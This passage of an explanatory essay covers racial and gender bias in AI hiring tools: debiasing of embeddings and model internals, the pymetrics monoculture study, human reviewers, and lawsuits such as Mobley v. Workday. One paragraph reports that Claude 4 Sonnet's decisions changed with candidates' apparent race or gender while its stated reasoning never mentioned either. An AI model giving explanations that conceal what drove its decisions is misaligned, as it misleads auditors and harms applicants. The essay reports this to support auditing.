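Another approach lets the model read the whole CV but prevents information about race or gender from affecting its internal calculations. It goes back to work on word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction in the lists of numbers that corresponded to gender. They then removed that direction from words that ought to be neutral:

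**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **g**) **g**

Here **v** is the word's list of numbers and **g** is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1. The product **v** · **g** measures how far the word lies along that direction. If **v** is (3, 4) and **g** is (1, 0), the product is 3 and the corrected list is (0, 4). After this correction, a word like "nurse" no longer leans toward either gender on this measure.

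Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the correction removed the stereotype by one measure but left much of the information needed to reconstruct it. Words that had leaned female, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", still had similar lists of numbers because they shared many other associations. A program could still tell most of them from words that had leaned male.

Karvonen and Marks applied a newer version to language models. At each layer of the network, they averaged the model's internal numbers for matched texts about Black and white people, and used the difference between the averages, suitably scaled, as the direction for race. They did the same for gender. But they moved each text to the midpoint between the groups instead of to zero:

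**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

The direction **u** again has a length of 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If those averages are 8 and 10, the correction moves everyone to 9. Moving them to 0 would give the model a value unlike any it normally processes. When Karvonen and Marks tried that on Google's Gemma 3 models, the models stopped producing valid answers.

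The correction runs while the model reads each application, so it requires no retraining. These are the racial gaps in interview rates, in percentage points:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small with Meta's description | 11 | Near zero |
| Four open models, with college names or highly selective hiring | Up to 7.6 | Typically below 2.5 |

All the "before" figures come from prompts that already told the model to avoid bias. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in short, artificial texts, yet the correction also worked on real CVs and on college names that had not been used to derive it. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about 1 point or less for three of the four models and by 3.7 points for the smallest. In cases without bias, the overall share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 percent.

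Gonen and Goldberg's objection still partly applies, because other parts of the model may contain enough information to reconstruct race in a situation that nobody has tested. The objection is weaker here because Karvonen and Marks measured decisions. If two matched applicants get the same decision, it matters less that a program could still guess their race from the model's internal numbers.

The method needs access to those internal numbers, so an employer that rents a closed model over the internet can't use it without the provider's help. Karvonen and Marks covered only two races, Black and white, and two genders, male and female. Finding a direction for disability or age would require separate data, and possibly a different method.

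### Checking the outcomes

An employer can also record whom its software recommends and compare the rates across groups. This catches problems that no auditor thought to test for, but the results depend on how the employer adds up the numbers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Every applicant had played online games from the company pymetrics that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database.

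Among applicants who stated their race, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants overall. The ratio, 0.90, passes the four-fifths rule. But Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data. These positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 and 15 percent.

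Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how pooling can hide this. Here is a version with numbers, in which 100 people from each group apply for each job:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 | 50 |
| Finance job | 30 | 50 |
| Both jobs together | 100 | 100 |

The totals are equal, but a Black applicant for the finance job has three-fifths the chance of a white applicant. The gap is 2.9 standard errors, which is too large to be a plausible accident.

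Adverse impact is a reason to investigate and does not prove unlawful discrimination. An employer can defend a difference in selection rates if the test is relevant to the job, and Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict who will do a job well. They also knew the race of only about 40 percent of applicants.

Even so, the result is relevant to the argument about skewed text, because the pymetrics models were not trained on text. The games included no questions about race, and the company tried to remove bias from every model. Differences between groups appeared anyway, possibly because the models learned to select people who resembled the current staff.

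Monitoring selection rates also misses some errors. The employer learns how well the people it hired do the job, but not how the people it rejected would have done, so it can't calculate what share of good applicants its software turned away. The lack of exploration in Wu and colleagues' game has the same effect.

### Adding a human reviewer

Employers often promise that a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington (2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled how much the advice favored one race. Without advice, people's choices showed little bias, but when the advice was biased, they largely followed it. A reviewer who sees only the software's recommendation may therefore approve it even when it is biased.

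Reviewers could instead make their own choice before they see the recommendation, or check a random sample of the applications the software rejected. Even a careful reviewer of the shortlist can't catch mistakes among the rejected applications, because the shortlist leaves them out. The pymetrics models rejected 42 percent of applications on average, and employers rarely looked at those again. The average position drew 2,404 applications, more than anyone could have read.

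### Whether people would do better

A biased model might still be an improvement on the people it replaces. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination is easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person. A manager who rejects an applicant can give a respectable reason and may sincerely believe it. Investigators can run the same application through an algorithm again under a different name, but they can't have a manager reconsider it with no memory of the first. They can also examine the algorithm's training data and the outcome its designers trained it to predict, if the law makes companies keep and disclose these records.

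Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models to see how each person would have fared in jobs they never applied for. No employer could do this with human recruiters. Karvonen and Marks reduced a bias that instructions had failed to remove, and they did it by changing the model's internal processing. Training courses can't change a manager's brain that directly.

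The main reply is that a flawed model can repeat its mistake at every employer that uses it. A prejudiced manager affects one company, and an applicant can try another. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that each screened applicants for more than one employer, so a rejection from one employer guaranteed a rejection from any other using the same model. Different pymetrics models also tended to reject the same people, partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

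Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were rejected by all ten. If each decision were independent and each position rejected 42 percent of applicants, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. This comparison exaggerates the problem because people who keep getting rejected also keep applying. A simulation of applications from randomly chosen people avoided that difficulty. They would have needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. No one in the simulation was unemployable, since even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 models.

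For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed the study in which 83,000 fictitious applications went to 108 large companies with various hiring methods. The rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce, so the employers' mistakes did not all affect the same people. Corrections also spread faster with a shared model, because fixing it once would help applicants at every employer that uses it.

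Another reply is that language models are much harder to inspect than the algorithms Kleinberg and his coauthors had in mind. A model's written explanation of a decision may be no more reliable than a manager's. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an auditor could not have detected the bias from the explanations alone.

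But auditors can do a paired audit without understanding the model, as long as they can run it many times. The greater obstacle is access, since an applicant can't run an employer's software on a thousand altered CVs, and pymetrics let outside researchers study its records only under a data agreement. The case for algorithms is therefore much stronger where independent auditors can test them than where a company keeps its model and records private.

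### The law on automated hiring

In the United States, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination in hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It covers practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally, which lawyers call *disparate impact*. A disparate impact claim about AI hiring software therefore doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. A 2025 executive order by President Trump questioned this form of liability, and Bommasani and colleagues write that the order's effect on employment law remains unclear.

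Regulators have used older laws against simple cases of automated discrimination. The AI Downside reports that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The claim concerned a fixed age limit rather than a bias learned from people.

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and to notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that the law had little effect because employers can decide whether it applies to them. The city's guidance also allows a vendor to pool data from several employers, which could conceal the kind of differences between positions that Bommasani and colleagues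 found.

Connecticut has gone further on liability. Under a law in force since October 1, 2026, employers can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they relied on AI, Mills reports. The AI Downside reports that the European Union has since adopted the proposed delay to the AI Act's rules for hiring systems, which will now apply from December 2, 2027.

The most closely watched lawsuit will test whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable along with the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, a federal judge refused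 to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger groups of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

Workday opposed that request on November 10, 2026, and asked the judge to break up the age group. In its filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software, that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

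If the judge agrees, the 15,000 applicants would have to pursue their age claims individually, which few could afford. A person with one rejection also has little chance of proving a pattern that appears only across thousands of rejections. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.
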